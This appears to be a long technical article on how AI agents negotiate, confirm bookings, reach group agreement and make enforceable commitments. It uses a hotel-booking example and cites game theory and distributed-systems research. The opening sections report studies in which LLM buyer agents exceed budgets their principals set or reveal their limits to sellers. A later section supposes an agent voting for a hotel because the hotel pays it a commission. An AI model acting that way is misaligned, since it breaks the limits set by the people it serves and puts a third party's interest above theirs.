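Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 50 products at five budgets, about 20,000 negotiations in all. Buyers had instructions to reject any price above their budget. GPT-4.1 went over budget 2.18% of the time, GPT-3.5 6.25% and Qwen2.5-7B 11.76%. None did so when the budget was at or above the retail price, and the failures came in harder cases, including some where the seller could not profitably meet the budget and the buyer should have walked away.

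When an agent offers more than its buyer is willing to pay, the failure is the easiest kind to repair, because a simple program can compare the offer with the limit. In the double auction in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), for example, any bid above the buyer's value is invalid. A $200 cap at a traveller's payment service would work the same way, by blocking any larger payment.

The way agents make offers may also matter. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) gave agents one command for binding offers and another for ordinary messages, so nobody had to guess whether "$180" was an offer. Zhu and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to read each conversation and decide what the price was and whether the buyer had accepted it.

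Five models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played 15,000 negotiations in the system that Bergemann and colleagues built. When a mutually beneficial deal existed, each model broke its own limit in less than 1% of cases. The instructions also required agents to calculate their gain before acting, so the separate commands may not be the only reason for this low rate. In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides, and sellers were more vulnerable in those cases.

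### Revealing the limit

An agent with a spending cap can still reveal the cap to the other side. Zhu and colleagues instructed buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their price towards that budget, even above the retail price, and the buyers accepted.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. One agent advertised that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle. It eventually paid $65, but revealing its limit may have weakened its bargaining position.

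A better design would withhold the exact limit from the language model so that the model can't reveal it. The traveller's agent could receive a target price of $170, while a separate program checks whether any higher price is acceptable. The hotel's agent could still find the limit by proposing $195, $200 and $205 and noting which prices are rejected, so the program should also restrict the number of attempts.

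A lower target might make the agent bargain harder too. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets obtained smaller discounts, with nearly 9 percentage points between the extremes. Part of this difference is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only complete a deal at a discount.

### Friendly and tough negotiators

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition at MIT to find out which instructions work best for negotiating agents. The 253 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. In about 120,000 negotiations, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often but claimed less per deal. Agents with more dominant instructions claimed more per deal and did not reach agreement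 significantly more or less often.

These are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The agent with the best overall results worked through its aims, price limits and the counterpart's likely priorities before it began negotiating. It reached agreement 81% of the time and claimed more value than 93% of the other agents.

Bergemann and colleagues found that the most successful model opened with high demands and conceded gradually, which earned it both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both measures. This is compatible with the result on warmth because the two studies measured different things, and an agent can thank its counterpart while still moving its price slowly.

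Telling an agent to bargain aggressively may not help much. In Project Deal, buyers with aggressive instructions paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.778). But the experiment had only 69 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Training has a stronger effect but involves a trade-off. When Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of negotiations, the models' share of the gains roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. After further training through trial and error, the models closed more deals again, but their share fell. The reward in this stage treated a sensible refusal the same as accepting a bad price, so the models learned to close deals.

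### When one side has the stronger model

Project Deal provides the best evidence on unequal agents, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and the goods belonged to real people. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of the market's four parallel runs. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the Opus runs led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

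Across all 782 deals in the four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did (p = 0.030) and bought it for $2.45 less (p = 0.015). These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. Participants barely noticed them, rating the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with larger sums. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed, using DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with a copy of itself as the baseline. Weaker buyers paid DeepSeek-R1 about 1% to 2% more, while weaker sellers received about 7% to 14% less from it. The average price was around $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect house sales and may not apply to booking a hotel room.

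A stronger model doesn't always help its principal. At the higher of two retail prices in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers earned more with GPT-4o-mini running the negotiations than with GPT-5.2, because the GPT-5.2 negotiations ended in more even splits. The researchers ran 240 negotiations for each model at each price. A model that tends toward even splits may suit a dispute between colleagues better than a purchase from a stranger.

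A protocol can leave less to negotiate, but even with offer limits and spending caps it can't make a weak negotiator equal to a strong one. With a fixed price, the traveller's agent only has to decide whether the room is worth the money, which a small model can do about as well as a large one. But because the hotel chooses that price, this protects the traveller only if her agent can easily compare it with other hotels' prices.

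## Confirming that an agreement has been reached

The traveller's agent accepts the room at $185. The hotel's agent records the booking and sends a confirmation, which never arrives. The hotel now expects a guest, but the traveller's agent can't tell whether its acceptance got through. The hotel's agent could ask for an acknowledgement of every confirmation, but the acknowledgement can get lost too. ATN has the same problem, because the responder never learns whether the receipt it sent arrived.

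### Why no number of confirmations is enough

In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray illustrated this difficulty with a story about two generals. Their armies are camped on opposite hills and will win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Their argument also applies to the booking if both sides insist on certainty. Suppose the hotel will turn away other guests only if the traveller is certain to cancel her backup reservation elsewhere, and she will cancel it only if the hotel is certain to turn the others away. If no message arrives, neither side acts. Now suppose some exchange does give both sides the certainty they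 want:

1. Among all the exchanges after which both sides act, take one with the fewest delivered messages, and call that number *n*. It is at least one.
2. The sender of the last delivered message acts. It has received nothing since, so it can't tell whether that message arrived. It would therefore also act if the message had got lost.
3. The exchange is supposed to guarantee that both sides act or neither does. So if this message and any later ones get lost, the intended receiver must act anyway.
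4. Both sides then act after only *n* − 1 delivered messages, which contradicts step 1.

The result holds even if every message happens to arrive, because the agents must choose their actions without knowing that. It also holds if the network eventually delivers every message but can take any amount of time to do so.

### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain what the messages fail to produce. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E*φ* means that everyone in the group knows *φ*, and C*φ* means that *φ* is common knowledge, then

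C*φ* = E*φ* ∧ EE*φ* ∧ EEE*φ* ∧ …

Each delivered message adds at most one level. When the acceptance arrives, the hotel's agent knows that the traveller wants the room at $185. When the confirmation arrives, the traveller's agent knows that the hotel's agent knows this. But the hotel's agent doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so the next level is missing.

If a protocol guarantees that both agents act or neither does, an agent that acts can infer that the other is acting too. So whenever both act, both know that they are both acting. The same inference applies to that knowledge, so both also know that they both know it, and so on without end, which makes their joint action common knowledge. Halpern and Moses show that if messages can get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. Since neither agent acts when no message arrives,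 neither can ever act under such a protocol.

People appear to escape this problem when they meet. In Halpern and Moses's example, two people shake hands on a deal and both see that they have done so. Agents that exchange messages have no such shared event. Even if every message arrives, uncertainty about when it arrives can prevent common knowledge. If a message takes either no time or 25 ms, the sender must wait 25 ms to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver must then allow another 25 ms to be sure that the sender has waited long enough. Each further level of knowledge about what the other agent knows takes more time, so the agents never reach all of them.

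A shared clock solves this problem. If delivery within 25 ms is certain and the message states when it was sent, its sending becomes common knowledge 25 ms after that time. The clock does not help with lost messages, but it can create common knowledge of facts that don't depend on messages. Suppose the agents already have common knowledge, from their shared protocol, that every unpaid reservation made today lapses at 18:00. At 18:00, it becomes common knowledge that the rule has taken effect. The agents still need a message to establish whether a particular payment arrived in time.

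According to Halpern and Moses, even when two generals don't have to attack at the same moment, no protocol can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. They add that a protocol can make this highly likely if the chance of losing a message is known and not too high.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that ten confirmations, which might seem nearly as good as common knowledge, can be of no use to two rational players.

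His game can be adapted to the hotel as follows. A room under repair has a 40% chance of being ready tonight, and only the hotel's agent learns whether it is. If the room is ready, the hotel's software automatically sends a notice, the traveller's software automatically confirms it, the hotel's software confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Both agents then choose whether to rely on the booking. The hotel's agent relies on it by turning away other guests, and the traveller's agent by cancelling her backup reservation. The table gives the payoffs if the room is ready, with the traveller's first.

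| | Hotel relies | Hotel plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller relies** | 10, 10 | −20, 0 |
| **Traveller plays safe** | 0, −20 | 0, 0 |

If the room isn't ready, anyone who relies on it loses 20 and anyone who plays safe gets 0. The hotel's agent therefore plays safe in that case. The rest follows step by step:

1. Suppose the traveller's agent has received nothing. Either the room isn't ready (60%) or it is ready and the notice got lost (40% × 10% = 4%). The chance that it isn't ready is 60/64, or 94%, so the traveller's agent plays safe.
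2. Suppose the hotel's agent has sent the notice and received no confirmation. Either the notice got lost (10%) or the confirmation did (90% × 10% = 9%). The chance that the traveller's agent received nothing, and so plays safe, is 10/19, or 53%. By relying on the booking, the hotel's agent would get at most 10 × 9/19 − 20 × 10/19 = −5.8. It plays safe.
3. Suppose the traveller's agent has confirmed the notice and received no further message. There is again a 53% chance that its own last message got lost. The hotel's agent would then be in the situation of step 2 and play safe, so the traveller's agent also plays safe.

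The same calculation applies after any number of confirmations. After twenty, both agents know the room is ready, and each knows that the other knows, but they still play safe and give up 10 each. A more reliable network doesn't help, because the chance that an agent's own last message was the lost one never falls below one half.

Fewer messages would work better. If the hotel's software sent a single notice and nobody confirmed it, the hotel's agent could rely on the booking whenever the room was ready, and the traveller's agent could rely on it whenever the notice arrived. The hotel's average payoff when the room was ready would be 10 × 90% − 20 × 10% = 7. This plan fails when confirmations are added, because a missing confirmation makes the hotel's agent doubt that the notice arrived.

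*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and, in some settings, with more than two players. By contrast, *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* finds that players can choose the risky but more rewarding action if the failure rate is low enough relative to the payoffs. It recommends paying more attention to the communication protocol than to the number of levels of knowledge. In the hotel's single-notice plan, for example, relying on the booking is worthwhile if the network loses less than a third of messages.

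The payoffs are easier to change than the network. If free cancellation reduces the loss from 20 to 5, the hotel's agent in step 2 could gain up to 2.1 on average by relying on the booking, so the argument that it must play safe no longer holds.

### Retries, identifiers and deadlines

Booking systems don't need common knowledge because neither side has to be certain of the other's action before it acts. The hotel can hold the room as soon as the acceptance arrives, whether or not its confirmation gets through. A traveller who receives the confirmation can be sure the hotel recorded the booking. The hotel can't be sure she knows this, so it carries the remaining risk.

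The traveller's agent can reduce that risk by resending its acceptance if it receives no reply. The table assumes that each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, and that the hotel's agent answers every copy it receives.

| Attempts | No acceptance reaches the hotel | No reply reaches the traveller's agent | The hotel has booked the room, but the traveller's agent doesn't know |
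|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.69% | 0.59% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.025% | 0.024% |

One attempt produces a reply with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so *n* attempts all fail with probability 0.19*ⁿ*, which shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. After three attempts without a reply, there is still an 85% chance that the hotel has booked the room, so silence does not amount to a refusal.

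A loss rate of 10% is far higher than normal. Internet connections usually resend lost data automatically, so agents are more likely to face a broken connection or a server that crashes after recording the booking but before replying. With such failures, one failed attempt makes the next more likely to fail. If the hotel's server is down, five attempts within one second are hardly better than one, so programs usually wait longer before each new attempt.

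If the hotel's agent treats each retry of the acceptance as a new request, the traveller may end up paying for three rooms. To prevent this, the traveller's agent attaches a *request identifier*, a unique number that stays the same in every retry. The hotel's software stores this number with the booking. When a retry arrives, the software finds the number and returns the original confirmation without booking again. Programmers call an operation *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect.

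A few details determine whether this works:

- The initiator has to choose the identifier. In A2A, the hotel's agent creates the task's identifier, so if the first reply gets lost, the traveller's agent never learns it.
- The hotel's software must save the booking and the identifier in a single step. If it crashes between the two, the next copy leads to a second booking.
- Every copy must have the same content. A language model that rewrites the request may change "one night" to "14 to 16 November". The hotel's software should reject a known identifier with different content.
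- The hotel has to keep the identifier for as long as a late copy could still arrive.

Deadlines limit how long the uncertainty lasts. The hotel can offer the room until 18:00 and count an acceptance only if it arrives by then according to the hotel's clock. This rule determines whether there is an agreement, but an agent that accepts at 17:59 may not learn until later whether its acceptance arrived in time. Accepting earlier is safer because it leaves time for several attempts.

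If the traveller's agent still has no reply, it can send a cancellation with the same identifier before it looks for another room. The hotel's software has to keep a record of this cancellation even if it has no matching booking. Otherwise a delayed copy of the acceptance could still book the room. The cancellation can also get lost, so this method works best for bookings that cost little to leave unused.

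### Two-phase commit

Some deals have more than two parties. Suppose the traveller wants the hotel room only if she also gets a seat on the 10.45 train. Her agent can find out whether each booking succeeded by retrying, but retrying can't prevent one from succeeding and the other from failing.

*Two-phase commit* is the classic protocol for this problem. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe it as a way for several databases to make a joint change or none at all. A coordinator manages the process, which here could be a travel platform:

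1. *Prepare.* The coordinator asks the hotel and the railway to prepare. If the hotel can provide the room, it reserves it, saves a record that will survive a crash, and replies that it is prepared. The railway does the same with the seat. Either can still refuse until it has sent this reply.
2. *Decide.* If both are prepared, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells them to complete their bookings. If either refuses or takes too long to reply, the coordinator tells both to abort.

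In the version that Gray and Lamport count, one participant starts the process without a request. A successful transaction with *N* participants then takes four message delays and 3*N* − 1 messages, which is five messages for the hotel and the railway. If each message takes 25 ms, the four delays add up to 0.1 seconds, plus the time needed to save the records.

The protocol *blocks* if the coordinator fails after both participants have reported that they are prepared and before either learns the decision. The hotel can't sell the room to someone else, because the coordinator may have told the railway to commit. It also can't complete the booking, because the coordinator may have decided to abort. If the railway is waiting too, asking it doesn't help, and both must wait until the coordinator recovers.

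Two-phase commit is consistent with the Two Generals result because it guarantees only that the hotel and the railway will never make opposite decisions. They may decide at different times, or never decide if the coordinator stays down. Blocking preserves *safety*, the guarantee that nothing bad happens, but not *liveness*, the guarantee that something good eventually happens.

A deadline would not solve this once the hotel has reported that it is prepared. If the hotel releases the room at 18:00 and the commit message arrives at 18:01, the traveller has a train ticket and no room. But a hotel has good reason to want a deadline, because a stranger's agent could act as coordinator, reserve its last rooms and disappear. For agents that don't know each other, a temporary reservation and a refundable ticket may be more practical than two-phase commit, even though they can leave the traveller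 with only one of the two bookings for a while.

*Three-phase commit* adds a step between preparing and committing. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), participants abort if the coordinator fails before all of them have acknowledged this step, and commit once all of them have. They therefore don't have to wait for the old coordinator, but a new one has to replace it. Gray and Lamport object that such designs often don't specify what a participant should do when two computers both claim to be the current coordinator.

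Gray and Lamport's solution, Paxos Commit, uses several coordinators. With 2*F* + 1 of them, the transaction can proceed even if *F* fail, so three coordinators can tolerate one failure. However, they assume that a failed computer simply stops. A coordinator that tells the hotel to commit and the railway to abort would break the guarantee.

### Agreement when some participants lie

A *Byzantine agent* is one that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different participants different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that a group using unsigned messages can reach exact agreement only if it has at least 3*B* + 1 members, where *B* is the number of Byzantine agents among them. A group therefore needs four members to tolerate one Byzantine agent and seven to tolerate two.

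To see why three members aren't enough, suppose Anna, Ben and Carla want to stay at the same hotel, and Anna's agent announces which one. The honest agents must all choose the same hotel, and if Anna's agent is honest, it must be the hotel it announced. Ben's agent hears "Harbour" from Anna's agent, but Carla's agent reports that Anna's told it "Station". There are two possibilities:

- Carla's agent is lying. Ben's agent must then choose the Harbour, because Anna's agent is honest.
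- Anna's agent is lying and really did announce a different hotel to each of them. Ben's and Carla's agents must then choose the same one.

Ben's agent receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to choose the Harbour in both. By the same reasoning, Carla's agent has to choose the Station if that is what Anna's agent told it. So when Anna's agent is the liar, the two honest agents go to different hotels.

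Adding a fourth agent, David's, solves the problem. After Anna's agent makes its announcement, the other three tell each other what they heard, and each takes the majority answer. If only Carla's agent lies, Ben's agent hears "Harbour" from Anna's and David's agents and "Station" from Carla's, so it chooses "Harbour". If Anna's agent lies, the other three are honest and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same choice. If there is no majority, they use a default they agreed on in advance.

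This solution requires that every message arrive unaltered, that the receiver know who sent it, and that participants be able to detect when an expected message is missing. Every agent must also be able to contact every other directly. The proof that 3*B* + 1 participants are enough also assumes that the honest ones follow the algorithm correctly.

Signatures remove the need for 3*B* + 1 participants. If Anna's agent signs its announcement, Carla's agent can't forge a different one. If Anna's agent signs two contradictory announcements, the others can compare them and expose it. Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is then possible with any number of liars. An encrypted connection isn't enough, because it shows Carla's agent who sent the message but gives it no proof that Ben's agent can check.

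### Groups of language-model agents

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by discussion. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of these starting numbers. The agents had no preference for any number. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short explanation, saw the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The discussion ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result.

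Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without Byzantine agents, using the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The agents all settled on the same valid number in only 41.6% of games.

| Games without Byzantine agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there might be Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, with no mention of them | 75.4% |
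| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

The task was easy, since every game would have ended in valid agreement if every agent had adopted the lowest starting number after the first exchange. The agents had no such rule. Their instructions were to look at what most agents were proposing and choose a number that would help the group agree, but these didn't cover what to do when every agent proposed a different number.

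The warning about Byzantine agents reduced agreement even though none were present, and removing the warning halved the time the group needed. This is inconvenient for developers, who usually want their agents to be cautious with agents they don't know.

In another test, Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones. They report that agreement collapsed with even one. That agent couldn't have blocked the result by its vote alone, because six of the nine votes were enough to stop the game. The honest agents must have failed to settle on a number or to recognise that they had done so. The group with four Byzantine agents had twelve members, just short of the thirteen that the classical limit requires.

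Most failures were timeouts, and the agents rarely stopped with an invalid result. For a group booking, a timeout is the better failure, because four friends with no reservations can try again without first having to cancel rooms at different hotels.

The percentages are less exact than they look. Berdoz and colleagues say they ran 25 games per configuration, but 600 games across the twelve configurations would be 50 each. They also tested only one strategy for the Byzantine agents. These agents had to send the same message to everyone, which makes them weaker than the liars in the classical problem.

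### What a simple filter can add

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked whether methods from distributed computing could help AI agents reach consensus. They used a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, in groups of 15 honest agents and a growing number of Byzantine ones. According to the classical theorem, such a group can tolerate up to seven Byzantine agents, but the groups often failed to agree well below that limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists.

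Anand and Pappas then added a filter in ordinary code. The filter removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before passing the rest to each agent's model. If the proposals are 3, 18, 20, 21, 22 and 48 and *f* is 1, the model receives only 18, 20, 21 and 22. The table shows the results with *f* set to 6, more than the actual number of Byzantine agents.

| Byzantine agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
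|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure is based on only ten games. In another test without the filter, the rate with two Byzantine agents went from 40% to 70% to 20% as the number of rounds increased from 10 to 20 to 30, so small differences mean little. The filter's advantage is much larger and appeared at three settings for the randomness of the model's output.

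The filter helped even without any Byzantine agents, probably because it left the models with few proposals to consider. With 15 proposals and *f* set to 6, at most three remain.

The test suited the filter because the Byzantine agents had instructions to push towards the ends of the range and didn't know that the filter would remove the numbers they were likely to propose. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer opponent could stay within the honest agents' range. In a network where not every agent could contact every other, the agents already agreed often without the filter, and it added little. Anand and Pappas counted any shared number as valid, while Berdoz and colleagues required it to be one of the starting numbers, so the two studies' success rates aren't comparable.

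### How far the results apply to stronger models

Companies often build agents on models much larger than these. Within the Qwen3 family, moving from 8 to 14 billion parameters raised valid agreement more than fourfold, so a frontier model would probably do much better at this game. But two sizes of one model aren't enough to predict how much better, or whether larger groups would still cause problems. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), which studied how models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters influence each other's beliefs, also warns that its findings may not apply to frontier models.

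Some evidence suggests that stronger models don't always make the same choice in the same situation. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) presented each scenario to a model five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 92.7% of scenarios, and GPT-5 did so in 61.4%. These tests measured how consistent one model is, not whether several agents can agree after seeing each other's proposals. Still, they show that a developer can't assume five copies of a model will independently choose the same hotel.

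The finding about the missing rule is more likely to hold for larger models, because it doesn't depend on a weakness of small ones. Even very capable agents may keep changing their proposals when several options are equally good and they have no shared way to choose. A better model may invent a sensible rule, such as taking the lowest number, but that only helps if the other agents choose the same one.

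### Leaving the agreement step to ordinary code

A developer can avoid most of these failures by giving the language model only the decision that requires judgement. For the four friends, each agent's model would choose a hotel from a fixed list, and a program would do the rest:

1. It checks that the choice is on the list and within the budget.
2. It signs the choice and sends it to the other agents.
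3. It runs a tested agreement algorithm, so that all the honest agents end up with the same four choices.
4. It applies a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as the most votes, with the cheaper hotel winning a tie.

In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, each agent called its model twice per round, once to propose and once to vote, so a game that timed out took 100 calls per agent. A program gives the same result every time, and an auditor can check it.

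The program can't improve the choices that the agents give it. Anna's agent can vote for an expensive hotel because the hotel pays it a commission, and the program will count that vote like any other. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* finds that some models reach confident agreement on false claims. If all four models wrongly place the Harbour next to the station, the program will book a hotel in the wrong location.

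The same division of labour works for the traveller's booking. Her agent's model decides whether to accept $185, and a program adds the request identifier, sends the acceptance, repeats it if necessary and tracks the deadline. The program should report the result to the model as confirmed, refused or unknown. If it reported a missing reply as an ordinary error, the model might treat the booking as failed and reserve a room elsewhere while the Harbour Hotel was still holding one for her.

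## Making promises enforceable from outside

The Harbour Hotel has confirmed a room at $185. If another guest offers $230 that afternoon, the hotel gains by selling the room again. A third party can remove this temptation by holding a deposit that the hotel loses if it breaks its promise, telling future guests about the broken promise, or making the hotel pay compensation.

### The life of a commitment

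KQML and FIPA-ACL defined messages by what the sender believes, which nobody else can check. The computer scientist Munindar Singh and others instead defined messages by the *commitments* they create. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) writes a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor promises the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent comes true. The hotel's promise is

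C(hotel, traveller, payment of $185 by 18:00 today, room for the night of 14 November)

*Tosca* (2017) shows how a program can work out the state of a commitment from recorded events. In its example, a merchant's quote creates the commitment, the customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant then has five to ship. The table applies the same states to the hotel and adds release.

| State | Meaning | In the hotel booking |
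|---|---|---|
| Created | The debtor has made the promise | The hotel's agent offers the room |
| Detached | The condition has come true, so the debtor now owes the result | The payment arrives at 17:30 |
| Expired | The condition did not come true in time | No payment arrives by 18:00 |
| Discharged | The debtor has delivered the result | The guest gets her room |
| Violated | The debtor did not deliver in time | The hotel has no room for her |
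| Released | The creditor has let the debtor off | She tells the hotel to give the room away |

The hotel cannot release itself from its promise to the traveller. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) examines the question of release in group chats, where an agent may hear from several people. If a colleague writes that the traveller no longer needs the room, the message is only evidence of what she wants, and the hotel's agent should ask her. If she has cancelled and the colleague then writes "go ahead after all", that message does not restore the promise.

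A debtor should also check that it can keep a promise before making it. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) calls a commitment safe if the debtor has enough control to guarantee the result. Promises from others can provide some of that control. A hotel that promises an airport transfer, for example, needs either its own driver or a commitment from a taxi company.

### Deposits

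A signed record of the commitment shows what the hotel owes, but it doesn't change what the hotel gains by breaking its word. In the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, each side still gets 5 by defecting against a cooperative counterpart and 3 by cooperating with one. The record gives the hotel a reason to cooperate only if someone will act on it.

Suppose each side leaves a deposit *D* with a travel platform and loses the deposit if the platform catches that side defecting. If the platform catches a defector with probability *p*, a defector's expected loss is *pD*.

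- If the counterpart cooperates, defecting brings 5 − *pD* and cooperating brings 3. Cooperating is better if *pD* > 2.
- If the counterpart defects, defecting brings 1 − *pD* and cooperating brings 0. Cooperating is better if *pD* > 1.

An expected forfeit above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other side does. With a 50% chance of detection, the deposit must exceed 4. The table shows the average payoffs with a deposit of 5, with the traveller's payoff listed first.

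| | Hotel cooperates | Hotel defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **Traveller defects** | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

A smaller deposit can fail by letting one side exploit the other. If the expected forfeit is 1.5, each side does best by defecting when the other cooperates and by cooperating when the other defects, so the exploited side has no better reply than to keep cooperating.

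The platform may also punish honest agents by mistake, with probability *q*. The deposit must then exceed 2/(*p* − *q*), because cheating raises an agent's chance of losing the deposit by only *p* − *q*. With *p* at 50% and *q* at 10%, the deposit must exceed 5, and an honest agent loses more than 0.5 per deal on average to mistaken punishment. If the platform punishes honest and dishonest agents equally often, no deposit is large enough.

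Deposits also tie up money. A hotel with 100 open bookings would need 100 deposits. A single deposit covering all the bookings would tie up less money, but the hotel could then break many promises and lose only one deposit. Deposits also don't help when an agent fails through incompetence, because they only give it a reason to keep its promise.

### Escrow and who decides

With *escrow*, a third party holds the payment. The traveller pays $185 to the platform, which passes it to the hotel once she has her room. A hotel that never intended to provide a room gets nothing. Escrow also protects an honest hotel, which knows before she arrives that the platform has the money.

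Escrow does not stop the hotel from selling the room to the guest who offers $230. The platform returns the traveller's $185, and the hotel is still $45 better off than if it had kept its promise. Requiring the hotel to put down a forfeitable deposit of more than $45, on top of the escrow, would remove this gain if the platform always detected the broken promise.

Someone must decide whether the hotel has kept its promise. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives that decision to the party that assigned the work. The other party submits evidence of completion, and the commitment counts as fulfilled only when the assigning party has verified the evidence. Insufficient evidence alone is not a violation, since the work may need more time. This suits agents on the same team, but if the parties are strangers, a guest could sleep in the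 room, reject the evidence and ask for her money back. A2A has the opposite problem, because the hotel's agent marks its own task as "completed".

A neutral arbitrator avoids both problems but costs money. The traveller and the hotel gain only $40 between them from this booking, and an hour of a human arbitrator's time could cost more than that.

A program is much cheaper where it can do the job. It can check whether $185 arrived before 18:00, or whether the booking is for 14 November. It can also check whether a guest's key opened the door, but if that information comes from the hotel's own lock system, the platform has to trust the hotel's data. A program can't easily decide whether the room was clean. The agents can sometimes replace a subjective term with one a program can check, such as "on the courtyard side" instead of "quiet", but a courtyard room may still be noisy.

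The rules also need a default for when nobody responds. If the platform pays the hotel 24 hours after the planned arrival unless the guest objects, a guest whose agent has stopped running loses her money. If it refunds her unless she confirms, a guest who forgets to confirm stays for free.

### Reputation and repeated dealings

Agents that expect to meet again can enforce promises without a deposit. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each round counts δ times as much as the one before. Both cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. An agent compares two totals:

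- Cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Defecting now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ ½, which means the next round must count at least half as much as this one. Since δ includes the chance that there will be a next round, a traveller with a 30% chance of returning to the city has a δ of at most 0.3, which is too low. A high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two agents that expect each other to defect every time also have no reason to change.

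Reputation extends this to agents that meet only once, because future guests can punish the hotel for how it treated an earlier one if they hear about it. If a broken promise leads to permanent retaliation only with probability *r*, δ must be at least 1/(1 + *r*). If half of all broken promises stay hidden, the threshold rises from one half to two thirds.

Permanent retaliation is also harsh, since one lost message or software error can end cooperation for good. Milder punishments let cooperation resume after a mistake, but they deter cheating less.

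### Cheap new identities

Reputation depends on agents keeping the same identity. If a hotel's agent can create a new decentralised identifier for free, it can break a promise, drop its old one and return as a newcomer.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied this problem and found that a large degree of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. A player who abandons a good name then has to accept that treatment again. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose newcomers are rare and get 0 instead of 3 in their first round. A cheat gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so cheating brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ ⅔.

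Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one, in which players distrust newcomers. Their proof covers a large population of randomly matched players who have finite lives, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. Distrust of unknown agents can therefore be necessary, even if most newcomers are honest.

An entry fee *F* has a similar effect. If newcomers who have paid it receive normal treatment, cooperation holds when δ*F* ≥ 2. At δ = 0.9 the fee must be at least 2.22. That is about 7% of the 30 that future cooperation is worth to an honest hotel, but 74% of the 3 that an honest traveller gains if she wants only one booking. The fee also gives her no reason to keep her promise, since she has already paid it and will not need another identity.

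A refundable deposit is fairer, because a participant who behaves well gets it back. A registry could also issue each hotel a single identity that the hotel can't replace, though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence of what a buyer authorised. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the buyer is absent. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2 is still a pre-release.

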